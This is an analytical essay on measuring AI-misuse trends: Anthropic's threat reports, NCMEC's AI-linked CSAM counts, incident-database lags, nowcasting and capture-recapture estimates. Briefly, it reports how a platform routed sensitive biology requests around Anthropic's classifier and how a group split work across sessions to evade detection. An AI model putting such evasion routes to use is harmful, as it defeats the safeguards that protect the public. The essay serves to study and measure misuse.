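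A real change is also likely, since AI models became much better at carrying out attacks during that year. Guru and colleagues report that low- and mid-skilled actors began to use Claude for live operations as well as preparation, but that the overall balance between early and late stages of an attack stayed stable. This stability fits poorly with the idea that attackers simply moved on to more dangerous techniques. It also fits poorly with the selection explanation, since a sample with many more risky accounts should contain more of the techniques that risky actors favour. It suggests that the change came from parts of the score that don't depend on techniques. Drifting classifiers could explain that, but so could a real increase in attacks that the AI runs by itself. Guru and colleagues argue that this autonomy makes the worst actors dangerous, and that the standard catalogue of techniques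 doesn't capture it.

The published figures are compatible with a real change that explains all of the rise, some of it or none.

Anthropic could narrow down the cause of the rise by publishing the share of accounts at medium risk or above in each half of the year, counting only accounts flagged by detectors that had been running unchanged since March 2025. It would need to score all of them with the same version of its classifiers. If the share still rose from a third to more than half, new detectors, new priorities and drifting scores could not be the main cause. If it stayed near a third, those changes probably explain most of the reported rise.

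### When offenders learn to avoid detection

An unchanged detector can become less sensitive as offenders learn how it works, making a growing problem look stable. If misuse doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 cases per million conversations while sensitivity halves from 90% to 45%, the hypothetical detector produces 1,898 flags, including false positives, which is one fewer than before.

Something similar happened by accident in Sweden, where researchers discovered a new variant of chlamydia in 2006. It lacked the stretch of DNA targeted by two common tests, which made up about 65% of Sweden's chlamydia testing. In the first half of that year, Sweden recorded fewer cases than in the same months of 2005. The share of positive tests also fell, so it didn't reveal the missed cases either. By early 2007, the variant accounted for between 20% and 65% of cases in the counties that had relied on the two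 tests. A third common test could detect the variant because it targeted a different stretch of DNA.

People who misuse AI try to avoid detection. Anthropic describes a weapons group in Yemen that hid the purpose of its software and split the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the aim. A detector that checks one session at a time would probably miss most of this, even if it did well on ordinary cases. In a dating-app fraud, Claude played fake users who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of a normal companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception. Counting accounts doesn't solve the problem either, because one account can serve many people. An account that produced a grant application for poxvirus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

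If the most capable offenders are the best at hiding, selection could have made the 832-account study understate the rise in the share of riskier accounts. If a riskier account's relative chance of entering the sample halved between the two periods, the second-half share at medium risk or above would have been about 72% with unchanged selection, instead of 56%. Improved detectors make this less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out.

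### When blocking removes cases from the count

Safeguards that block harmful requests can also lower the count of misuse cases even as more people attempt misuse. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block some prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. Suppose 1,000 people try to build ransomware with a provider's model one year, and all succeed. The next year 2,000 try, but new safeguards stop 60% of them, so 800 succeed. A report that counts only completed misuse would show a 20% fall, which is a real improvement, but one that counts every attempt would show a 100% rise.

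Blocking may also remove cases from studies that need detailed records. Someone whose first request is blocked leaves little to analyse, so a repeat of the 832-account study could miss many of the people the new safeguards stop. If those safeguards work best against the most dangerous requests, the accounts left in the study would seem less dangerous than the full group that tried to misuse the model.

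A blocked request can lead a company to discover misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed it to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if Claude still received any request it would normally reject. If the change worked, Anthropic's classifier would have blocked fewer of the platform's requests even though the chikungunya research continued.

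## Was the same thing counted each year? Reports of AI-related child abuse material

A count can also rise because the people who report it change what they include. This happened to some of the most widely quoted figures on AI misuse. American companies that learn of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, a national system run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require companies to look for such material, as Shehan (2026) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, so each company largely chooses its own detection rate.

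NCMEC began tracking reports with a link to generative AI in 2023.

| Period | AI-linked reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 485,000 |
| All of 2025 | 1.5 million |

The annual figures come from an early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, and the New York Times published the half-year figure in July 2025. Two months later, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave 440,419 reports for the same six months. That is fewer than the 455,000 the newspaper attributed to Amazon and OpenAI alone, so NCMEC must have revised the data or counted something slightly different. Either way, the number of reports rose about 319-fold in two years.

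### One checkbox with several meanings

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, a company should tick it for a file that it believes was generated by AI. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies used it much more broadly. She and her colleagues had interviewed AI companies, other online services and NCMEC, and learned that a tick could mean that a user had made an abusive image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known abuse image to a chatbot. It could also mean that the company had found photographs of real abuse, taken long before generative AI existed, in the data it was gathering to train a model. Companies could explain in a text box which of these they meant, but they didn't have to.

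These events are so different that their sum is hard to interpret. If a chatbot refuses a typed request, no image exists, but the company may still file a report. OpenAI, for example, reports requests as well as uploads, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A photograph in training data is evidence that a real child was abused, but not that anyone misused AI.

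Reports can also be counted in the total without the checkbox. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains that the AI-linked reports include those with files that its own staff judged to be AI-generated, along with other files, chats and activity with some connection to AI. In June 2026, more than three years after the counting began, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) sent NCMEC a list of questions about these reports, beginning with a request to define a "generative AI nexus".

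### Amazon's million reports

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's checks of data it had collected to train its AI models. The Star reprinted the investigation as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had collected the data from the public web and other outside sources. Its software compared the files' hashes, which work like digital fingerprints, with a database of known CSAM and automatically reported apparent matches to NCMEC. Amazon removed those files before training. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

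Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025. So at least 78% of the reports described as a wave of AI-generated abuse images contained no AI-generated images. Amazon also said that it had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

In April, Amazon's answers to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley showed how high the false-alarm rate was (Amazon, 2026). Its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 of the year's reports and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew them. Searches for rare events often produce more false alarms than real cases, but seldom 250 times as many. If the error rate was the same throughout the year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports in the first half concerned real abuse material of any kind.

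Amazon had opened a separate reporting account for these scans in 2024. Pfefferkorn calculates that the account filed about 84 reports a day that year and more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. The number most likely rose because Amazon scanned much more data or used a looser threshold. The increase is not evidence that anyone was misusing an Amazon model.

### From a checkbox to a Senate bill

Most of the 485,000 reports resulted from a faulty match in Amazon's software. A July 2025 New York Times article, headlined "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", didn't explain what the reports contained. NCMEC's September post didn't call them AI-generated images, but it gave no breakdown either, and it quoted an NCMEC vice president saying that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

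A press release for a Senate bill then cited the New York Times and said that, according to NCMEC, AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill was meant to help keep CSAM out of AI models. Its supporters did not know that the count they used as evidence of the problem consisted mostly of one company's attempts to keep out such material.

Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the New York Times ran a minor correction. Even after that, MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*, an article about Amazon's disclosure, misdescribed the 485,000 reports as reports of AI-generated material.

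Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC. Amazon could have explained its reports in two sentences when it started sending them. NCMEC designed the form, had known for at least a year that companies interpreted the checkbox differently, and let the public misunderstand the figures for six months. She wants a form on which companies can state exactly how AI was involved.

NCMEC replied that it had begun a project, expected to take several years, to modernise the system and allow more detailed reports. But it said that a better form would help only if companies filled it in, and that Amazon had chosen to provide almost nothing, not even the file or its hash. It also said it had learned about the false positives only the week before. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said in its defence that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these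 reports would lack the detail needed to act on them.

Both sides are partly right, because there were two separate errors. NCMEC could have prevented the headline about AI-generated images by adding a checkbox for training data, but the checkbox wouldn't have revealed that 99.6% of the matches were wrong. Only Amazon could find that out, by having people look at the files. A warning that reports will lack detail gives no reason to expect that they will be false.

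### What remains without Amazon

Taking 1.1 million Amazon reports from a total of 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. NCMEC sorted these by how AI was involved.

| Part played by AI | Reports in 2025 (at least) |
|---|---|
| Companies found CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users tried to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
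| Users engaged with or altered a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

These categories add up to 330,000, which leaves about 70,000 reports missing, seemingly because NCMEC couldn't classify them. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page leaves the first five categories unchanged but raises the last from 133,000 to more than 200,000, which brings the sum to about 397,000. NCMEC doesn't explain the revision. The later version also no longer mentions Amazon and gives the total for 2025 as "more than 400,000", so the official figure for the same year has fallen by almost three quarters. For about half of the remaining reports, it isn't known how AI was involved in the abuse.

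The known half is also hard to describe with a single number. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That figure is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows of the table, and four fifths of it comes from the fourth, which NCMEC elsewhere describes as users engaging with or altering an existing file. Someone who uploads an abuse image to a chatbot has committed a serious crime, but may not have tried to generate anything.

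Reports still rise steeply without Amazon. Removing Amazon only from the 2025 total understates the rise, because its scanning account also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the AI label, other companies and the public filed about 36,000 of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports, and reports excluding Amazon's grew about eightfold from 2023 to 2024 and elevenfold from 2024 to 2025. Pfefferkorn went too far when she concluded in January that "there never was a massive increase" in AI-generated material. She relied on an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", but two months later NCMEC put them at 400,000. Many of these reports are unclear too, so they don't prove that there was a massive increase.

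Most of the 400,000 non-Amazon reports seem to date from the second half of 2025. The New York Times figures imply about 105,000 in the first half, including 75,000 from OpenAI, which leaves about 295,000 for the second. This near-tripling could reflect a surge in abuse or another company starting to file many reports. One candidate is X.AI, the developer of Grok. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, X.AI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, more than 90% of which originally had too little user information for the police to act on. The committee doesn't say how many were linked to AI. If all of them were, X.AI would account for about a third of the 400,000.

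### Childlight's rise of 8,400%

In November 2026, Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, announced a rise of 8,411% in what the website for its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) calls "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". This matches the percentage increase from 4,700 to 400,000, so Childlight must have left out Amazon's reports. With them, the rise would have been almost 32,000%.

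The figure is described less carefully than it was calculated. The 400,000 are AI-linked reports, not reports of AI-generated images, so the description repeats the misreading of 2025 in a milder form. "Globally" also overstates the coverage of data from one American system, although more than three quarters of CyberTipline reports involve users outside the United States. Childlight knows about these problems. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight warned that an apparent surge in AI-generated material may come from the way companies report, and recommended that reports distinguish wholly synthetic images from altered pictures of real children. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) adds that the researchers think better detection may have contributed to the increase.

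The size of the rise depends heavily on which reports are counted. NCMEC does not break down its 2023 reports by category, but no category can have contained more than that year's total of 4,700. Dividing each 2025 figure by 4,700 therefore gives the smallest rise consistent with the published counts.

| Case definition | Reports in 2025 | Multiple of the 2023 total |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI link, as first published | 1.5 million | 319 |
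| Any AI link, without Amazon | 400,000 | 85 |
| Possessing, generating, trying to generate or altering | 182,000 | 39 |
| Possessing, generating or trying to generate with a text prompt | 37,000 | 8 |
| Possessing or generating | 7,000 | 1.5 |

The last row comes closest to what most people mean by a rise in AI-generated CSAM, and it shows only that such reports rose by at least about 50%. The true increase was probably much larger, because probably not all of the 4,700 reports were of this kind, and some of the unclassifiable reports from 2025 must have been. But the published data can't show whether the increase was fivefold or fiftyfold.

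The starting year, 2023, is also a poor baseline. In October 2023, NCMEC added the option to flag files as AI-generated, so companies had it for at most three months of that year. Some AI-linked reports from the first nine months probably went uncounted because companies had no simple way to mark them, making increases measured from 2023 look larger than they were.

### Evidence of a real rise

Unlike the checkbox totals, NCMEC's own count comes from staff examining many of the reported files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. This is strong evidence that AI-generated CSAM is common and that companies fail to label most of it. If companies labelled files as thoroughly as NCMEC does, their count could rise about 14-fold with no change in the number of files.

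The 158,000 is a three-year total, though, so it can't show a trend without a figure for each year. Even annual figures would depend on how many files NCMEC reviewed. It labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, and if it had reviewed half as many the year before, it would have found fewer AI images then. Its reviewers may also have become better at recognising AI images, or worse as the images became more realistic. As with COVID-19 tests, the share of newly reviewed files that were AI-generated would be more informative than the number.

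The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose 2.8-fold.

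IWF's figures have a clear advantage over the CyberTipline's because the charity's own analysts decide what counts, whereas the CyberTipline relies on hundreds of companies with different reporting practices. A change in Amazon's software could not have affected IWF's totals. But the analysts search for material as well as responding to reports, and the totals don't show whether they spent more time searching in 2026 or looked in new places. The numbers are also small enough that one large collection could account for most of the increase, since one person with an image generator can produce thousands of pictures.

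Reports from victims don't depend on how hard analysts search. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes British under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves and said someone had faked or manipulated them. IWF calls this an increasingly prominent threat. Such reports can increase because more children hear about the service, and a child can't always tell whether an image was made with AI. But these biases are mostly different from those affecting IWF's searches or NCMEC's checkbox.

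Together, this evidence makes it likely that the number of AI-generated CSAM images really rose between 2023 and 2026. Image generators have become better and easier to use since 2023, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM. None of the sources gives a believable figure for the size of the rise, because none holds search effort and case definition constant.

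### How one reporter or one rule can create a trend

When a few organisations supply most of the reports, a change at one of them can greatly alter the total. Suppose 20 companies each file 1,000 reports in one year. The next year, one of them installs a new scanner and files 25,000, while the others still file 1,000 each. The total more than doubles, from 20,000 to 44,000, although 19 of the 20 companies saw no change. A breakdown by company would show this. The same risk applies to all CyberTipline reports, not only those related to AI, because five companies filed more than 75% of them in 2025.

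Amazon's reports should be left out because of their content, not their number. If one company released an image generator with poor safeguards, a real surge in abuse would also show up mainly in that company's reports, and leaving them out would hide most of it.

A change in reporting rules can affect the number of reports as much as a change in one company's software. In 2024, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which for the first time required online platforms to report child sex trafficking. Shehan told the Senate that platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than 12 times as many. She attributed the increase to the new law and said that NCMEC was starting to see a more realistic picture of a crime that platforms had rarely reported. NCMEC knew when that rule had changed and how, but nobody announced when a company started using the checkbox for AI-linked reports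 differently, which changed what counted as a case.

What companies report is changing again. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* describes improvements companies have made since Grassley's inquiry began in April 2026. Amazon's staff now check apparent matches from the public web before the company reports them. If Amazon's scans find as much suspect material in 2026 as in 2025, it will file a few thousand reports instead of 1.1 million. Publications such as HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* still cite the old total of 1.5 million, and anyone who compares it with the 2026 total may see a dramatic fall. X.AI has begun to include users' image-generation prompts in its reports. If its earlier reports were among the 145,000 with no text prompt, similar reports in 2026 may move to the category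 for attempts to generate CSAM. That category could then grow several times over even if users' behavior doesn't change.

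## Cases reported late and cases never reported

NCMEC's total for 2025 shrank by almost three quarters after publication, but counts in incident databases usually grow, because editors keep adding old cases. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023, based on the AI Incident Database. A year later, Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gave 233 for 2024 and called this an increase of 56.4%. That implies a 2023 total of about 149, so editors had added about 26 incidents for 2023 since the earlier report.

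### Why the latest figures look low

A database is missing more of last month's incidents than of last year's, because journalists and editors have had less time to find them. Even if incidents occur at a steady rate, the count therefore seems to fall at the end. *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024), an article by the privacy software company Surfshark, shows how this can mislead. Surfshark downloaded the AI Incident Database on 16 January 2024 and counted 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth. It concluded that companies seemed to be starting to prevent such incidents.

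Missing entries may explain part of this fall, but probably not all of it. Even if all 26 incidents added later had happened in the second half of 2023, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. The count for the early months may have been unusually high because ChatGPT was new and journalists were eager to write about its mistakes. Prevention is a less likely explanation, since the count reached a new record in 2024.

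Late entries also distort comparisons between whole years. The 56.4% increase comes from comparing a new total for 2024 with a total for 2023 that editors had been adding to for an extra year. The first published totals, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, give an increase of 89%. Both date from soon after the year ended, so that comparison is fairer if editors work at a similar pace each year.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares 362 incidents in 2025 with 233 in 2024, an increase of 55%. But 233 seems to be the original count for 2024, without incidents added later. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists the 83 incidents that editors added in April and May 2025, 12 of which happened in 2024.

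| Totals compared | Growth from 2023 to 2024 | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As the annual reports compared them | 56% | 55% |
| First published total for each year | 89% | 55% |

Measured the same way each year, growth in the incident count slowed considerably, though someone reading the annual reports would think the growth rate was constant.

The incident total for 2025 is still growing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them happened in 2025, so three months of additions raised that year's total by about a tenth. Analysts can avoid this problem by waiting. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) describes a chart based on another database, AIAAIC. The chart stopped at 2021 because entries for 2022 were still going through a lengthy verification process. A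 chart made this way is always more than a year out of date.

### How nowcasting fills in recent months

Nowcasting makes it possible to use recent figures without waiting for them to be complete. The simplest version is a single division:

**estimated events = events reported so far ÷ share expected to be reported by now**

If a database contains 40 incidents from last month, and it usually has half of a month's incidents by this point, the estimate for the month is 80. The statistician Jerald Lawless set out methods for making such estimates in a 1994 paper on events that have occurred but haven't been reported yet. Insurers do something similar when they set money aside for accidents whose victims haven't filed a claim.

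The difficult part is estimating the share. Abraham and colleagues did so for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. They tried three types of curve, and a log-normal one fitted the delays best. The logarithm of the delay in days follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, so:

**share reported within t days = Φ((ln t − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 30 days, the value is (3.40 − 2.84) ÷ 2.59, or about 0.22, which means 59% of reports come within 30 days. Half come within 17 days and 74% within 90 days, but 12% take more than a year.

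Suppose that exactly 100 incidents happen every month, with these delays. On the last day of December, the database will look like this:

| Month | Incidents that happened | Share reported so far | Incidents in the database | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 100 | 76% | 76 | 100 |
| October | 100 | 71% | 71 | 100 |
| November | 100 | 64% | 64 | 100 |
| December | 100 | 44% | 44 | 100 |

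The raw count falls by more than 40% in three months, although the number of actual incidents stays the same. December's share is below 59% because nearly all of its incidents are less than 30 days old. If 200 incidents had happened in December, the database would contain 88 of them, only 38% more than for November, but the nowcast would correctly show that incidents had doubled.

In practice, the nowcast would rarely be so exact. Even if an analyst knew the delays perfectly, the December estimate would have a 95% range of roughly 80 to 120 because of chance. The range is proportionally far wider when the numbers are small. The AI Incident Database has between zero and four self-driving car incidents a month. Two reports from December would give an estimate of 4.5 incidents, and a third would raise it to 6.8.

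Analysts can also easily underestimate the delays. On 31 December, the data can include an incident from November only if someone reported it within two months, so a simple average of known delays is too short. Analysts usually correct for this by estimating in steps what share of incidents are reported within a given time, using only incidents old enough for each step. For example, if 80% of the incidents reported within 90 days were reported within 30, and 90% of those reported within a year were reported within 90 days, then 72% (80% of 90%) of those reported within a year were reported within 30 days.

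The curve for self-driving cars may not describe the longest delays well. Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months because 95% of the delays in their data were six months or shorter, but their curve puts that share at only 82%. If the curve is right, the count for a month that ended seven months ago should still rise by about a fifth, but their method leaves it unchanged. They also discard delays of more than five years as invalid, though some are real. One incident that editors added in spring 2025 dates from 2017.

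Delays also differ between types of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day and the mean is 17 days, and 97.7% of reports come within four months. Correcting a four-month-old count for late reports would therefore mean adding only about 2% based on the recent deepfake data, compared with 29% based on the curve for cars. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often took several years to come to light. Reporting has sped up less than these figures suggest, because a deepfake from 2024 could not have had a delay of several years by 2025. But that alone is unlikely to explain a median of one day.

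### From the news to the database

Deepfake counts take more than a few weeks to become nearly complete, even though the median delay is one day, because an incident can be in the news for a long time before an editor adds it to the database. AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the publication of the first report about it. Abraham and colleagues subtract the incident date from the report date, which seems to measure the same thing. If so, their nowcast corrects for delays in news coverage but not for the time editors then take to add the incident.

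The second delay can be much longer than the first. In 2025, Atherton explained that the press had covered many deepfakes from Africa and elsewhere when they appeared, but that the database had added them only recently, partly because it lacked resources. One was a video from October 2023 that falsely showed Zambia's president withdrawing from an election. The database added it about a year and a half later.

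Analysts could also estimate this delay from the date each incident entered the database, but editors' delays don't follow a stable pattern. In 2026, fake videos about an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and then its earlier coverage. The search added 15 incidents from a country of about 1.6 million people to the database within three months, six of them from 2025. Analysts could not have predicted that search from earlier delays. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a place.

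### Why company reports resist the correction

A nowcast works only if delays depend on how long it takes to find and report events. But how long a company takes to publish a case depends largely on when it decides to issue a report. Some cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were about nine months old when published, and others were only a few weeks old.

If a company breaks up ten operations a month and publishes a report each March and September, then at the end of August the public knows of none of the operations from the previous five months. The number reported so far and the share expected by then are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A few weeks later, readers learn about every case the company chose to include. Analysts can't rely on the schedule either, because the company may hold a case back while the police investigate, or publish early because a journalist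 has found out.

Company reports can also make delays in incident databases look shorter than they are. The AI Incident Database lists an Anthropic report on influence operations, stolen passwords, recruitment fraud and malware as a single incident, dated 23 April 2025, the day Anthropic published the report. The recorded delay is therefore zero, although the misuse must have happened earlier. If editors often use the publication date when they don't know the incident date, some of the one-day delays recorded for deepfakes may be artificial.

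The timing of ban totals is simpler because Anthropic groups bans by half-year, but it uses the date of the ban, not the date of the misuse. If Anthropic clears a backlog of old cases in July, the total for the second half of the year will rise because of misuse that happened in the first half.

### Estimating cases that nobody reports

Nowcasting can't estimate cases that will never be reported. Analysts derive the delay curve from reported events, so 100% on the curve means all the events that anyone will ever report. If a fraud victim tells nobody, the count will never include that fraud.

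Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals, can sometimes estimate the number of unreported cases. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish they catch later have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

Two lists of malicious groups can take the place of the two catches. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the lists, m the number of groups on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that is also on the first should be about the same as the share of all groups on the first:

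**m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one AI company finds 200 groups and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The first company found 20% of the second company's groups, so it probably found about 20% of all groups, which would put the total at about 1,000. Together the two companies found 320 different groups, which leaves about 680 that neither has found.

The formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and no answer at all when there is no overlap. Statisticians therefore often prefer Chapman's version:

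**N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

For these lists, the estimate is 978, with a 95% range of about 700 to 1,260. So even under ideal conditions, it could fail to show a 20% rise.

Now suppose the companies start sharing leads. The second company can still investigate only 150 groups, but it finds more of them by following up the first company's cases, so the overlap rises to 60. The simple formula then gives 200 × 150 ÷ 60, or 500, which is half the earlier estimate even though the number of malicious groups hasn't changed.

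A constant amount of sharing would do less damage to a trend, since a constant bias cancels out. Let dependence be the number of times more likely a group on the first list is to be on the second than a group picked at random. Then, apart from chance:

**estimate = true total ÷ dependence**

In the example, the second company found 30% of the first company's groups but only 15% of all groups. Dependence is the ratio of these two rates, which is two, so the estimate is half the true total. Changes in how closely the companies cooperate can therefore distort trends. If they agreed to share more intelligence, the estimate could fall sharply even if misuse did not.

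### Why the assumptions fail for AI misuse

The method assumes that both lists draw from the same population, that they are independent, that all groups are equally easy to find, and that analysts can tell when two entries refer to the same group. In each row below, the true number of groups at any one time is 1,000.

| What happens | First list | Second list | In common | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
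| All assumptions hold | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Companies share leads | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |
| New groups replace half the old ones between lists | 200 | 150 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Both lists cover only the 100 cases that make the news | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| A fifth of groups are careless and the rest are careful | 160 | 160 | 74 | 346 |
| Most groups use only one of the two services | 140 | 140 | 16 | 1,225 |
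| Analysts miss a third of the matches | 200 | 150 | 20 | 1,500 |

The population of people who misuse AI changes constantly as groups form, split up and move between services. Capture-recapture also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a group's chance of being on another, but a banned group may give up or move to a competitor. If most banned groups give up, few will appear on another company's later list, and the estimate will be too high. If most move to the competitor, they will be more likely than other groups to appear on its list, and the estimate will be too low.

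The two main incident databases are far from independent, since both rely on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. In the table's example, each database finds 80% of the 100 cases in the news. Capture-recapture then estimates the 100 newsworthy cases exactly but misses the other 900. A large overlap between two databases can therefore make them look nearly complete when both miss the same cases.

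Comparing a database with a company's own list doesn't solve this problem, because the AI Incident Database includes cases from reports by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reports that companies must file with regulators would be a more independent source. The European Union and California require such reports for some serious incidents, but neither requires the authorities to publish them.

Skilled groups are much harder to find than others. In the table's example, each company finds 60% of the 200 careless groups but only 5% of the 800 careful ones. Careless groups make up 72 of the 74 matches, so the estimate of 346 is much closer to the number of careless groups than to the total of 1,000. It leaves out most of the careful groups, which investigators should worry about most. If companies became better at finding careful groups, the estimate could rise sharply with no increase in misuse.

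Groups that use only one service cause the opposite error. Suppose 400 groups use both companies' models, 300 use only the first company's, and 300 use only the second's. Each company finds a fifth of the groups on its own service. Only groups that use both can appear on both lists, so the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Groups that run open-weight models on their own computers cannot appear on either list, so the method leaves them out. These two errors can partly cancel, but nobody could tell by how much.

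Matching is difficult because a company sees accounts, not people. Another company might know the network behind Anthropic's 5,380 fraudulent accounts by different email addresses and give it a different name. Rhiannon Weaver and Michael Collins faced a similar problem in 2007 when they applied the method to fake websites that steal passwords. One scam could use many web addresses, so they had to group the addresses into scams.

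Incidents can be just as hard to match. In late 2025, AI-generated videos seemed to show Kosovars abroad arriving at airports to vote, some for Prime Minister Albin Kurti and some against him. The AI Incident Database has one entry for each side. Another database could reasonably combine them, and an analyst would then have to decide whether the two databases shared one case or two.

### What a third list adds

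You can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other, but a third can help. Suppose A and B are the two companies that share leads, and C is a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. C works independently and finds 100 groups.

| Lists that include the group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| A only | 126 |
| B only | 81 |
| C only | 71 |
| A and B | 54 |
| A and C | 14 |
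| B and C | 9 |
| A, B and C | 6 |

A's and B's lists have 60 groups in common, so an estimate from those two lists alone gives a total of 500, which is too low. C found 10% of the groups on A's list, 10% of those on B's and 10% of those on both. If C also found 10% of all the other groups, its 100 groups imply the correct total of 1,000.

Analysts seldom know in advance which list is independent. Log-linear models, which explain the number of groups in each row by the effects of the lists and the links between them, allow every pair of lists to depend on each other. The number of unseen groups is then:

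**unseen = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B × A and C × B and C)**

The numbers above give 639 unseen groups. Adding the 361 known ones again makes 1,000.

This calculation assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong among groups that are on the third list and groups that aren't. That assumption can't be tested from the lists alone, because doing so would require knowing how many groups are on none of them. The result also depends heavily on small numbers. If three groups had appeared on all three lists instead of six, the estimate of unseen groups would have been half as large.

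In 2014, Bernard Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, used this kind of model to estimate that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The police, charities, local councils and other sources had identified 2,744. Other researchers have since questioned how reliable the estimate is, partly because few victims appeared on more than one list. Lists of AI misuse could easily have the same weakness.

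### A minimum instead of an estimate

When some groups are harder to find than others, it may be wiser to look for a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao proposed one that uses only the number of groups that appear on exactly one list, f₁, and on exactly two, f₂. With k lists:

**unseen groups ≥ ((k − 1) ÷ k) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

If many groups appear once and few appear twice, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. When some groups are harder to find than others, the formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen groups, because the hard-to-find ones make up a larger share of the unseen groups than of those seen once or twice. In the three-list example, 278 groups appear once and 77 appear twice. The formula gives at least 335 unseen groups, so the total is at least about 700, which is correct but well below the actual 1,000.

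The formula's minimum can exceed the true number, though. In the earlier example, where most groups use only one service, it gives a minimum of 1,225 groups when only 1,000 exist. Missed matches also push the minimum up, because they turn one group on two lists into two groups that each appear once. A minimum is also weak evidence of change. If it rises from 700 one year to 900 the next, the true number may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

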